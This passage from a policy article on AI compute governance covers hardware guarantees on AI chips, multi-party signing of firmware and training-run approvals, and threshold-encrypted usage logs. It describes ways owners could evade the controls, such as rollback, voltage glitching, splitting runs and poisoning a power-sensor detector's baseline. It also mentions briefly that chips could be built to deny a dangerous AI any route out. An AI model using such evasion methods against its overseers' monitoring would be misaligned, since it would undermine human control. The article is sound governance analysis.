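However, an interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything that passes between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. The figure falls to 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips and 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network. They favour putting the interlock in the network interface controller. This controller connects chips to the rest of the data centre, and another manufacturer can replace it. The interlock wouldn't have direct access to traffic on the fast links from there, but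 it could read the chip's memory.

One chip's share of a huge training run can look like any other batch of multiplications, so the guarantee processors have to combine their records. To enforce a cap on the computation used to create a model, each processor would attach a log to its outgoing data, listing the operations that every contributing chip has performed.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed on only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. A log with a separate entry for each chip gives the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

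The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. A simple version would show inspectors that someone had opened it. A more ambitious version would detect a break-in, for example through a conductive mesh in its walls, and permanently disable the chip. It would need a battery to keep its sensors working while the chip is unplugged, and it would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

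Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. This matters for joint control because approvers can reverse a bad rule with another update but can't restore a chip that the tamper response has destroyed.

### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original concept of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* already describes a design in which several parties sign the device's firmware and renew it through regular broadcasts. According to the memo, on-chip checks would remove the need for chip registries or even human inspections, and a coordinated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

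Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) worked out the components and proposed k-of-n approval for updates in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report from the same month. They reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which was not meant to meet all their security requirements. They left several questions about updates for later research, including how to handle a faulty update or a deleted key, and what would happen if approvers could change the list of voters.

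The three April 2025 reports, which ARIA commissioned, are more cautious. Petrie and colleagues concluded that relying entirely on the device would be unjustified until it had been widely used. Early flexHEGs would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of the chips' owners and locations. The reports also broaden the definition of a flexHEG to include devices that follow rules set by their owner or only produce evidence about the chip's work, as well as those that enforce rules signed by several states.

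Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that used high-resolution measurements of power use. Such measurements can help identify the type of work a chip is doing, but taking them from outside the chip is much simpler than controlling its data path. For a fuller version, they proposed a research effort costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts.

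They thought deployment could follow within two to four years if the result fitted easily into existing data centres. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to include the result in new products. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which would barely have been possible even on the fastest of these schedules.

### Checking the signatures on an update

New rules reach a flexHEG as a firmware update. The approvers who sign it could be governments or, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest, representatives appointed to a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Suppose there are five approvers, A to E, and at least four must sign. The chip's owner receives the new firmware with seven signatures attached and loads it into the guarantee processor.

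In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the processor hashes the firmware, then checks the signatures in order and keeps a list of the approvers whose signatures pass.

| Signature from | What the processor finds | Approvers counted so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | 1 |
| F | F is not an approver | 1 |
| B | Valid | 2 |
| B again | B already counts | 2 |
| C | Signature belongs to an earlier draft | 2 |
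| D | Valid | 3 |
| E | Valid | 4 |

On reaching four, the processor accepts the update. Without E's signature it would get to the end with only three and reject the file.

C's failed signature doesn't use up C's vote, because the processor adds an approver to its list only after that approver's signature passes. A correct signature from C later in the file would still count. If a failed signature did use up the vote, anyone who handled the file could cancel a vote by inserting a false signature ahead of the real one.

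However, the test for duplicates compares the approvers' names, not their keys. If the stored list contained one public key under two names, whoever held the matching private key would have two votes. Approvers would need to check for this whenever they adopted a new list.

Each approver also has to know what it is signing, and people can't easily read compiled firmware. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues envisages open source code that chip owners could compile into firmware themselves. Approvers could do the same and compare cryptographic hashes of the results, if the same source code always produces an identical file.

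An attacker might also interfere with the signature check itself. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which the attacker disturbs a chip's power supply just as it checks a signature, so that an invalid signature passes. Raising the number of required signatures from one to four gives little protection if the attacker can disturb the final yes-or-no decision. A common defence is to make the chip repeat important steps and look for inconsistent results.

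### Different thresholds and new approvers

Petrie and Aarne suggest that small changes could need fewer signatures than large ones. A new ruleset might need signatures from four of the five approvers, while changing a number in a settings file, within a range fixed by the ruleset, might need only three. A wider range would give a bare majority more power. If the number were a cap on training operations and the range ran from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, three approvers could cut the cap from its maximum to a tenth of that in one step, but they couldn't cut it to zero.

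The lower threshold also makes it easier to approve contradictory settings, since two groups of three may share only one approver. If that approver signed both versions, different data centres could have different caps.

An update can also change the threshold or the list of approvers, which is much harder with Petrie's off-switches because manufacturers fix the public keys in the circuits. For example, five states that require four approvals could admit two more states and require five approvals out of seven, without changing the hardware.

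Changing the list of approvers should require at least as many signatures as any other decision. Suppose there were five approvers, and new rules needed four signatures but a new list needed only three. Three approvers could remove the other two, set the threshold at three and then pass any rules they liked. Requiring all five signatures to change the list would prevent this, but any approver could then veto its own removal, and losing one key would make the list impossible to change. The processor should also check a new list for errors before installing it, because an update that named five approvers and set a threshold of six would block all later updates.

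A chip that misses an update, for example because it was in storage, still holds the old list of approvers, so it can't verify the signatures of those who joined later. Its owner could install the missed changes in order, but until then the chip will accept rules signed by the old approvers. If one government starts with sole control and then signs an update giving control to five, it could still write new rules alone for any chip that hasn't installed that update.

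If an attacker could use a quantum computer to work out one approver's private key from its public key, the same method would presumably reveal the other approvers' keys, so requiring joint approval would not protect against this attack. This is a strong reason to use the quantum-resistant signatures that Petrie and Aarne recommend.

Such signatures typically take up a few kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for the common kind. That would be a lot of data for a chip with 10,000 off-switches that each need a signature, but a flexHEG might need only a handful of signatures every few months. Approvers could switch to the larger signatures later through an update, but only before anyone broke the old ones, because the processor would use the old signatures to check that update.

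Approvers might also secretly sign a second, looser ruleset for their own chips. Anyone who has a signed update can prove who signed it, but proving that an approver has not signed another update is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think it would probably require evidence from every device that holds the approver's private key.

### Making owners install new rules

An approved update has no effect on a chip until someone installs it. If flexHEGs only provide attestation, Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary installation sufficient, because each signed statement identifies the rules the chip was following. Suppose version 5 of a ruleset caps training at 10²⁶ operations and version 6 lowers the cap to 10²⁵. An owner who stays with version 5 can prove only that its chips kept to the old cap, and other governments can respond to that. If flexHEGs are supposed to prevent violations, however, voluntary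 installation lets an owner avoid the lower cap by not installing version 6.

Even when governments rely on attestation, the timing of updates can cause problems. Aarne and Petrie point out that without rollback protection, an owner could attest to running version 6 of the firmware, then return to version 5 and exceed version 6's cap. Rollback protection prevents this but gives an advantage to whoever updates last. A state could wait until its rivals had installed version 6, then train a model that their chips would no longer allow.

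Aarne and Petrie would force updates by giving each firmware version a lifetime, such as three months, which a clock on the device would track. A chip whose firmware expired would lock down or fall back to a baseline ruleset, unless approvers had extended the firmware's lifetime. The earliest versions might last only a month, so approvers could replace faulty ones quickly. They could lengthen the lifetime once the firmware proved stable, or shorten it if AI began to change faster.

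Petrie and Aarne describe another method, in which each operating licence specifies the oldest firmware version that may run. For example, a chip running version 5 might have a licence that lasts until the end of March and allows version 5 or later. If approvers publish version 6 in February, the owner can ignore it until April, when the next licence requires version 6. Shorter licences would bring new rules into force sooner but create more work for owners.

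This method separates approving a ruleset from making everyone use it, and the two decisions could have different thresholds. Both decisions need protection. Otherwise, whoever signs the licences could require version 7 of the ruleset before anyone had approved it, and every chip would stop working when its current licence expired.

The chip also needs to measure time reliably. If it counted clock cycles instead of using a real clock, an owner could leave it idle and save its remaining time under the old rules for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a remedy, though these would require owners to disclose more about their work. A battery-powered clock inside the enclosure would avoid the problem, because the old rules would expire whether or not the chip was running.

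### Dalrymple's requirements

In his February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) defined a flexHEG by its requirements. The owner must be able to trust that no future update will let an authority secretly read or alter the owner's data. The authority must be able to trust that it can prevent forbidden computations, even if the owner has covert help from foreign governments.

He wants all this to work on a chip that can receive data but physically can't send any out. That would protect the owner's secrets and deny a dangerous AI system a route to the outside world. But such a chip couldn't send attestations, so approvers would have to rely on expiry dates to make its owner update.

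Dalrymple also insists that the hardware restrict an owner's work only under openly disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut down the chips. Four of the five approvers could still publish a rule that stopped every chip, but owners would know which rule was responsible.

He would allow policies to contain some confidential data, such as data for security evaluations. This exception could bring back a secret means of control, because an owner cannot tell whether a confidential test is fair or designed to fail a particular company's model.

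He wants approvers to be able to update policies quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, to respond to an AI catastrophe. Five governments can't deliberate in ten minutes. They would have to agree on emergency measures in advance and let software sign them, or allow fewer approvers to act in an emergency.

Delivering signed messages to chips is also difficult. If a chip needs a new one every ten minutes, a short fault in the broadcast could stop every data centre in the system. If it can run for three months without one, an owner can block an emergency message and keep using the chip. Approvers could choose an interval in between, but shortening it to enforce emergency messages faster would make chips less able to keep running during a fault.

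Dalrymple wants a quorum, meaning enough approvers to pass a decision, to be able to change the quorum rules. One government or a small group could then start the system and share control later without making new chips, though this wouldn't oblige them to admit anyone. He also wants updates to be able to rule out some future policies irreversibly, so that approvers can credibly promise never to restrict certain kinds of computing.

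### Rules about future rules

An irreversible limit would protect owners from approvers who later change their minds. Under four-of-five approval, any four approvers can normally impose any rule. With an irreversible limit, the guarantee processor would also check the content of each new ruleset and reject any that violated the limit, even if all five approvers had signed it. Aarne and Petrie think this could make k-of-n approval more acceptable, since states without a veto would have less to fear from the others.

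The processor can apply a limit only if someone has stated it precisely, which is easiest when the limit is a number. For example, approvers might promise never to lower the cap on training below 10²⁴ operations. They could keep that promise and still prevent most training by banning one type of operation that it requires.

Broader promises are harder to put into code. For example, a permanent limit might forbid any rule that makes a chip report to an authority. A new ruleset could send no reports but still force the owner to report, by keeping the chip from running until the owner presented a certificate from an inspector who had read the chip's logs. Aarne and Petrie see similar difficulty in defining a ban on rules that favour or disadvantage particular states.

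According to Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, a solution would require designers to create a formal language for writing rules, define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in it, and enforce those definitions through a bottom layer of firmware that no update could change. The language would have to be general enough for future needs but simple enough for people to work out what a rule could do.

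If approvers could write rulesets as arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem would limit the check. The theorem implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem as a possible obstacle to checking AI workloads, and it also applies to rulesets.

Petrie and colleagues conclude that limits on future updates are most likely not feasible, at least in early flexHEGs. They add that those with the power to set the rules might not bind themselves even if they could.

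The unchangeable layer would also have to be correct from the start. If a flaw in it let attackers install unsigned rules, the approvers couldn't repair it on existing chips, even unanimously. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne warn that with a permanent fallback ruleset, approvers could fix security flaws only if users cooperated. Giving a limit an expiry date, perhaps five years away, would reduce this danger, but the promise to owners would end on that date too.

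### Rules that can only loosen

Aarne and Petrie describe a simpler limit, a ratchet that lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. It may not need a formal language. If owners can refuse updates and their existing rules never expire, they will install a new ruleset only when they expect to benefit. Because approvers can't take away existing permissions, owners don't have to trust whoever holds the keys in ten years.

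The initial ruleset would then have to be strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. New chips might start with a ban on all computations above a moderate size, and approvers would add exceptions as they learned which kinds were safe. Almost all existing chips would have no such restrictions, so the restricted chips might go first to data centres that only run approved models. Research would move to the restricted chips gradually after a pause.

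A ratchet works badly if the danger turns out to be greater than governments first thought. More efficient algorithms could make computations below the original limit dangerous, and approvers could not lower the limit on chips already in use.

Security fixes face the same obstacle. For example, the original firmware might be meant to stop training at 10²⁵ operations but have a bug that lets an owner reset the count. For the owner, the fix would only make the firmware stricter, and a company exploiting the bug would have the most reason to refuse it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a ratchet without forced updates can't make users patch such flaws.

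Approvers would still have some influence over owners who refused an update. Aarne and Petrie suggest that research chips could withhold advanced models from any chip that couldn't attest to sufficiently recent firmware. An owner who wanted those models would have to install the update, including any new restrictions in it. This would help get flaws fixed, but it would also let approvers tighten the rules for anyone who needed the newest models, which the ratchet was meant to prevent.

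## Joint approval of large training runs

A flexHEG ruleset applies to every computation a chip might do. Approvers could instead judge computations individually. A company would need their signatures for each very large training run, and the chips wouldn't start the run without them. Smaller jobs would need no approval. This idea has not been implemented, and descriptions of it range from a footnote to about a page.

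### Voting on a single run

In the version by Sastry and colleagues, several parties share control of a metaphorical "start switch" for large uses of computing power. They cast digital votes or vetoes on the riskiest training runs and inference jobs (in which a trained model produces answers). AI chips and their software would begin a job only after every party had signed it. Within one country, the approvers might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

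The paper compares joint approval to permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people act together. The comparison supports the principle that one person shouldn't be able to start a large training run alone. But the people who share a nuclear lock serve the same government, whereas ten governments voting on a training run may want opposite things. Because a nuclear lock always guards the same weapon, its users also don't have to work out what they are being asked to allow, as approvers of a training run do. The chips then have to confirm that they are running what was approved.

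Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes joint approval in a proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would let states import the most advanced chips only if they complied with an international agency's safeguards. Joint approval is one of several chip features that members could require in the third of four phases, after a chip registry and audits of suppliers. All parties would have to approve a training run, which Belfield likens to distributing a veto. He argues that this would discourage smuggling because a diverted chip would be useless without approval.

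That argument holds only if the chip needs approval for every job, which would make the scheme close to an operating licence. If only very large runs need approval, a smuggler can still sell the chip to someone with smaller jobs.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, attaches permission to an amount of computation. A "governor", by default the company selling the chips, would license a certain amount of training or inference, after which the user would have to ask again. He adds in a footnote that the chips could require signed messages from N of M governors. (His N is the number of signatures needed, which is k in k-of-n approval.)

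Aguirre also suggests controlling the links between chips. Each chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or each pair could need explicit permission to communicate. He mentions only one governor for the links, but approving them could require the same number of signatures. Training a large model currently requires very fast links between many chips, so approvers who controlled the links could ignore small jobs and vote only on large clusters.

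Sastry and colleagues support their warning about veto power by noting that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable progress before, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. They also warn that companies may try to use state power for their own ends. A company that wants to stop a competitor's run would need to influence only one approver if approval must be unanimous, but four under a 7-of-10 rule.

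### From declaration to execution

None of these papers describes the procedure in detail, but it might work as follows. A company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold for presumed systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. It has 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run will take about 72 days. The approvers are ten governments, seven of which must sign.

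1. The company writes a declaration describing the model's design, the training program, the data (as fingerprints), the total number of operations and the chips it will use.
2. It sends the declaration to all ten governments with a risk assessment. Belfield suggests that such an assessment cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, information security, and plans for testing.
3. Seven governments agree. They sign one file containing the declaration's fingerprint, a run number, the list of chips, an expiry date and a limit of 2.5 × 10²¹ operations per chip.
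4. The company loads the file onto its chips. Each chip counts the signatures, finds its own number on the list and sets its meter.
5. The chips work until their meters reach zero or the approval expires.

Approving the whole run takes seven signatures, whereas licensing each chip separately would take 140,000. Belfield expects only a few companies to attempt the largest runs, once or twice a year, so officials could consider each request themselves. Governments could also keep their private keys offline between votes.

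Keeping the run going is harder. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips (cited in Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). At that rate, the run in the example would have about 700 failures, or one every two and a half hours. The approval would have to list spare chips, or every replacement would need seven new signatures. It would also have to remain valid after restarts, so each chip would need to keep its meter reading in memory that the owner can't rewrite.

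Developers also make changes during a run, such as removing faulty data, and any change to the declaration changes its fingerprint. Approvers might fix the model's size and the total computation but let the developer adjust the rest. The more the developer can adjust, the easier it becomes to train a model the approvers didn't expect.

In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari groups these proposals with jointly approved operating licences as a single mechanism. He rates it "speculative", meaning that he found a concept without a clear route to implementation. But Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version of his controls. The two are partly judging different things, since a chip may be able to check signatures and meter its work before anyone has designed the rest of the system.

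Ansari lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond, how to select the signatories, and how much approval would delay a run's start. In the example, infrequent voting makes the keys easier to protect, and one government that didn't respond could block the run only if approval had to be unanimous. The chips could check the signatures in moments, so nearly all the delay would come from the governments' deliberations. A company could plan for a few weeks of review before a 72-day run, but not for a new vote after every hardware failure.

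### What the approvers would need to see

The governments can't judge a run from its fingerprint, so the company has to send them a declaration with some information about it. Sastry and colleagues note that leading AI companies may restrict details of a training run to a select group of employees. Even the amount of computation could help competitors and rival states estimate what it would cost to build a similar model. If the declaration goes to ten governments, it could leak from any of them, including those that vote against the run.

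The paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. A proof about the size of the planned run could be fairly simple. The number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A run with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The company could commit to both numbers in encrypted form and prove that the result is below the 5 × 10²⁵ limit without revealing either number to the approvers.

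This would prove something about the plan, but the company could then train a different model. A proof that it had followed the plan would have to cover the training calculation itself. *OVIG* (2026) describes current systems for such proofs as costly and difficult to deploy for routine large-model training.

Approvers also can't learn from a proof whether the finished model will be dangerous. As Belfield notes, people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, which is why governments use computation as a rough proxy for capability. He also suggests independent evaluations throughout training. Approvers could authorize the run in stages, with each stage depending on the latest results.

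Alternatively, the company could show the details to a trusted intermediary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a mutually trusted data centre that could check the model's design or test results and report only the answer. This avoids the need for a cryptographic proof, but the company and the governments would have to agree on a facility that none of them could secretly control.

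### Matching the run to its declaration

The signatures show only that approvers accepted a declaration, not that the chips are doing the work it describes. One chip's share of a training run can look like its share of any other, so a company could obtain approval for one model and use the allowance to train another.

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where code runs isolated from the machine's owner. It could sign a report on the program and its data. In April 2026 Ansari judged that the technology needed more research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. He noted that existing versions didn't support work spread across several AI chips, while the largest runs use thousands. The flexHEG proposed by Petrie and colleagues would add a separate processor to check the program and its data.

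*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates of their work, confirming, for example, that a model came from particular code and data. It also proposes combining these certificates with offline licensing so that chips refuse work that breaks the rules. Because a chip can certify work only after doing it, approvers might approve the run one week at a time, checking each week's certificates before approving the next. In the example, a week's allowance is 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the company could divert nearly half of the EU's threshold amount before anyone noticed. Daily allowances would reduce this to 7 × 10²³ operations, but the governments would have to sign every day and could no longer keep their keys offline for long.

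Certificates are only as reliable as the chips that sign them. Inspectors who don't trust the chips could repeat short stretches of the run on other machines and compare the results. These stretches are nearly reproducible if the developer has committed to a starting state and the order of the data. Repeating the whole run wouldn't help because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two runs with different random starting points produce different but equally valid models. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified stretch.

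*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional repeats with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The model in the example is 200 times larger than the largest of these.

Repeating stretches of a declared training run can confirm that the run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. A company could overstate how much computation its run needs and use the surplus to train a second model. Inspectors could look for this by measuring how much computation each repeated stretch requires.

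They could also monitor a chip from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (inference and idle time). It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference jobs, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

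This is good evidence that inspectors could detect training on a chip declared for inference, although Kimpson used a small model and didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector. It doesn't show that they could tell an approved training run from an unapproved one. The detector also needs recordings free of hidden training to learn from. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault.

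### Splitting a run

If only runs above a certain size need approval, developers have a reason to split them. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the company in the example could divide its run into six jobs of about 8.3 × 10²⁴, each continuing from the model that the previous job saved. Chips that metered each job separately would allow all six without a signature. To prevent this, each job's declaration would have to include the history of its starting model, and the chips would need a reliable record of that history, such as the logs proposed for flexHEGs.

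A developer can also transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller model by having the large model write training data for it. Aguirre would count the computation behind the large model towards the smaller model's total. A chip couldn't enforce this rule from the data alone, because text written by a model can look like any other text.

The company could also spread the run across several sites. In low-communication training, groups of chips train separate copies of a model and only occasionally exchange compressed updates, which can travel over an ordinary internet connection. Rahman simulated a developer using many small sites, each below the size at which one proposed treaty would require registration. He found that such a run could exceed existing and proposed computation thresholds, though it would cost more than a run in a single data centre. His simulation extrapolates well beyond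 published experiments, so its results for the largest runs are uncertain.

Low-communication training would especially weaken Aguirre's link controls, because the sites don't need fast connections to one another. This kind of training would matter less if every chip needed a signature for any work. If only runs above a certain size needed approval, chips at each site would need evidence that they were part of a larger run, and a developer trying to avoid a vote would have a strong incentive to hide that evidence. Rahman's recommendations include tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers. Both could also help find older chips, which wouldn't check for approval.

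### Moving work to inference

Developers can get more out of a trained model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that rules based on training computation don't account for this. In the paper's illustration, a capability takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts. If joint approval were required only above 10²⁵ operations, the smaller run would not need it.

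Sastry and colleagues would include risky inference jobs, and Aguirre would meter inference as well as training. But inference often arrives as a constant stream of requests from customers and their software, and governments couldn't vote on each one. They could instead approve a deployment of a particular model on particular chips, up to a maximum speed. Aguirre proposes a starting limit of 10²⁰ operations a second. All 20,000 chips in the example perform less than a tenth of that, so the company could run one model on its whole cluster without reaching the limit.

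Inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the ones that scored well. A company could produce the answers on chips approved only for inference and make the adjustments on chips outside the system. A sensor like Kimpson's on the approved chips would detect only permitted work.

Requiring approval for inference as well would make this harder, but it would also make a refusal more disruptive. If governments refuse a training run, the company loses a planned model but can use its chips for something else, whereas declining to renew approval for a deployment shuts down a service that people already use.

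## Joint control over usage records

Approving a training run determines what a company may do with its chips, but governments would need usage records to find out what it did with them. The company would want to keep much of the records' contents secret. Joint control could apply here too, so that several parties must agree before anyone reads a record.

### What a chip could record

| Record | What governments could check | Current state |
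|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | Whether a training run stayed below a cap | The H100 has counters, but they aren't built to resist its owner |
| Firmware version | Whether the chip follows the current rules | The H100 can sign a report of it |
| Times switched on and off | Whether someone had an opportunity to tamper with the chip | Described only |
| Fingerprints of a model's weights or training data | Which model the chip was working on | Described only |

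Ansari notes that the H100's counters cover memory use, power and traffic between chips. They were meant for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so he considers them the weakest basis for metering use if the owner cheats. Aarne and Petrie would have owners explain any period when a chip was off, since an owner could have used that time to open the device.

### Shavit's on-chip logs

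The flexHEG work on logging draws on Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which suggested that firmware should occasionally freeze a chip and copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The firmware would also store a fingerprint of the copy in memory that the owner can't rewrite. The timing has to be random, or the owner could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

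The fingerprint reveals almost nothing by itself, but it commits the owner to an account of what the chip was doing. For each snapshot, the owner would need a training transcript containing the program's settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors could repeat short stretches of training to check that the transcript produces weights matching the fingerprint.

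The inspectors would receive only the transcript's fingerprints. The owner would load the real files into a neutral cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster would output only whether the transcript had passed.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 chips, each saving a snapshot about once every ten days, and the limit on a training run is about 10²⁵ operations. Inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end.

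Shavit did not solve the hardest step, detecting forged transcripts reliably and affordably. In 2026 Ansari still classed this kind of proof as "requires R&D". Firmware also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until someone finds one.

A flexHEG could keep a much fuller log, including the instructions sent to the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a description of these instructions would take up about 10 kilobytes a second per chip. A 72-day training run on 20,000 chips would therefore produce about 1.2 petabytes, which skilled engineers would need a lot of time to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners could store such logs locally and export them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box. Another option is to give regulators access after a delay, when the secrets in the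 logs are less valuable.

### Why owners would want to keep the records closed

A competitor could learn from an instruction log how a company designs and trains its models, without paying for the company's failed experiments. Simpler records can also reveal a company's plans. A sudden drop in the operation count across a large cluster may mean that a training run has ended and that a new model may be coming. Even a fingerprint can confirm a guess, because anyone with a copy of a file can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. If a log held a fingerprint for each training document, a publisher could find out whether the company had used its books.

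A defence ministry's operation counts and power-on times would show how much computing capacity it has, how much it keeps in reserve and when it is unusually busy. An attacker could use the firmware version to identify known flaws the ministry hadn't fixed. Petrie and colleagues warn that verification requiring extensive transparency could compromise national security and speed up the transfer of technology between rivals, making an AI race worse.

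*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) points out that hardware for monitoring the largest AI projects could also be used for unreasonable surveillance of people doing legitimate work.

### Who can open a record

In most of these proposals, the chip's owner decides what to disclose. Shavit calls his system non-coercive because it needs the owner's continuing consent, although he would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Petrie and colleagues write that a government might order a user to send information, but in almost all cases the flexHEG itself would not force the user to do so. Aarne and Petrie add that a user could stop providing evidence at any time, though other states might retaliate. The flexHEG design also aims to prevent secret access, including through a surveillance backdoor.

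A second arrangement lets one authority collect records remotely. Government demands for chips to report their location fit this arrangement, and some optional features of the published designs come close to it. In one version of Shavit's system, each chip sends its fingerprints to a server that the inspectors trust, and can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. The server's operator never sees the weights, but could stop any chip by withholding confirmation. Petrie and Aarne describe an option in which chips request permission from an outside system to communicate with one another. Before any work began, these requests would reveal to that system how the owner had arranged a cluster.

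Under a third arrangement, several parties would have to agree before anyone could read a record. Shavit doesn't propose this, and Petrie and colleagues discuss joint signatures for licences and rulesets, not for opening records. The following example is therefore an illustration, not a published design.

### A record that takes three of five key holders to open

Suppose a company in country A owns the chips. The governments of countries A, B, C and D and an international agency each hold a share of one private key, as they would for a joint signature, and any three of them can together open a record. Each share is a point on a curve, and it takes three points to determine the key.

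As an example with small numbers, suppose the key is 7 and the curve is 7 + 2x + x². The five holders' shares are the curve's heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three holders could calculate the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which three holders take part. Two shares wouldn't be enough to determine the key. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few shares reveal nothing about the key.

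The records could then work as follows:

1. Each day, the chip writes a record of its operations, firmware version, power-on times and fingerprints. It encrypts the record with a new key made for that day, then encrypts the daily key with the holders' joint public key.
2. The chip numbers and signs the encrypted file and passes it to the company, which stores it. The chip then deletes the daily key.
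3. Months later, government B suspects that the company exceeded a training cap in March, and asks to open that month's records.
4. Government C and the agency agree. The company gives the encrypted files to the agency's inspectors.
5. B, C and the agency each apply their share to the encrypted daily keys and send the results to the inspectors. Combining the three results unlocks the daily keys without ever reassembling the private key.

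| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| The company | That the holders want its March records |
| The inspectors | Everything in the March records, but nothing from other months |
| B and C | Whatever the inspectors tell them |
| A and D | Nothing from the records, and perhaps not even that anyone opened them |

The inspectors would still have only fingerprints of the weights and data. To check those fingerprints, they would need the company to load the matching files into something like Shavit's neutral cluster. The joint key therefore protects the recorded counts and times, while the company keeps control of the weights and data, its most valuable secrets.

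The company could also refuse to hand over the March files or say that it had lost them. Encryption can't prevent this, but the numbering would expose the gap. If the chip has just produced record 400 and the company has everything except records 60 to 90, inspectors know which records are missing but not why, since a failed disk would leave the same gap. Keeping a second copy elsewhere would make that excuse less believable. If the key holders also controlled the company's operating licences, they could refuse to renew them until the files appeared, but this would harshly penalize a company that had lost the files by accident.

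Collusion is harder to detect with records than with licences. If governments secretly agree to issue a licence, they have to give the signed file to someone who will load it onto a chip, and that file is evidence. They can secretly open a record on their own computers without leaving a trace.

Three holders would still need the encrypted file to read a record, so storing it with the company gives some protection. If the chip sent its records directly to an outside server, the company couldn't withhold them, but it also wouldn't know when three holders had opened one. A spy might also copy the company's files. Any three holders who had kept their old shares could then read the stolen copies years later, even if the group had since issued new shares.

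The company could add a second layer of encryption with its own key, so that opening a record would require the company's cooperation as well as that of three holders. This would give the company a veto, but it can already block an opening by withholding the file. Inspectors would therefore lose little, and the extra layer would protect the company if someone stole its files.

The holders could also fail to agree. Government A could protect the company by persuading two other holders to refuse. If three holders lost their shares, nobody could open the records again.

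### Asking a yes-or-no question instead

Governments may not need most of what a record contains. If an agreement caps training at 10²⁶ operations, they mainly need to know whether a run stayed below the cap.

Petrie and colleagues describe how the guarantee processors in flexHEGs could add up the operations in their logs and sign a statement that the total was below the cap, without releasing the total. The statement would be the same whether a company had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or 9 × 10²⁵.

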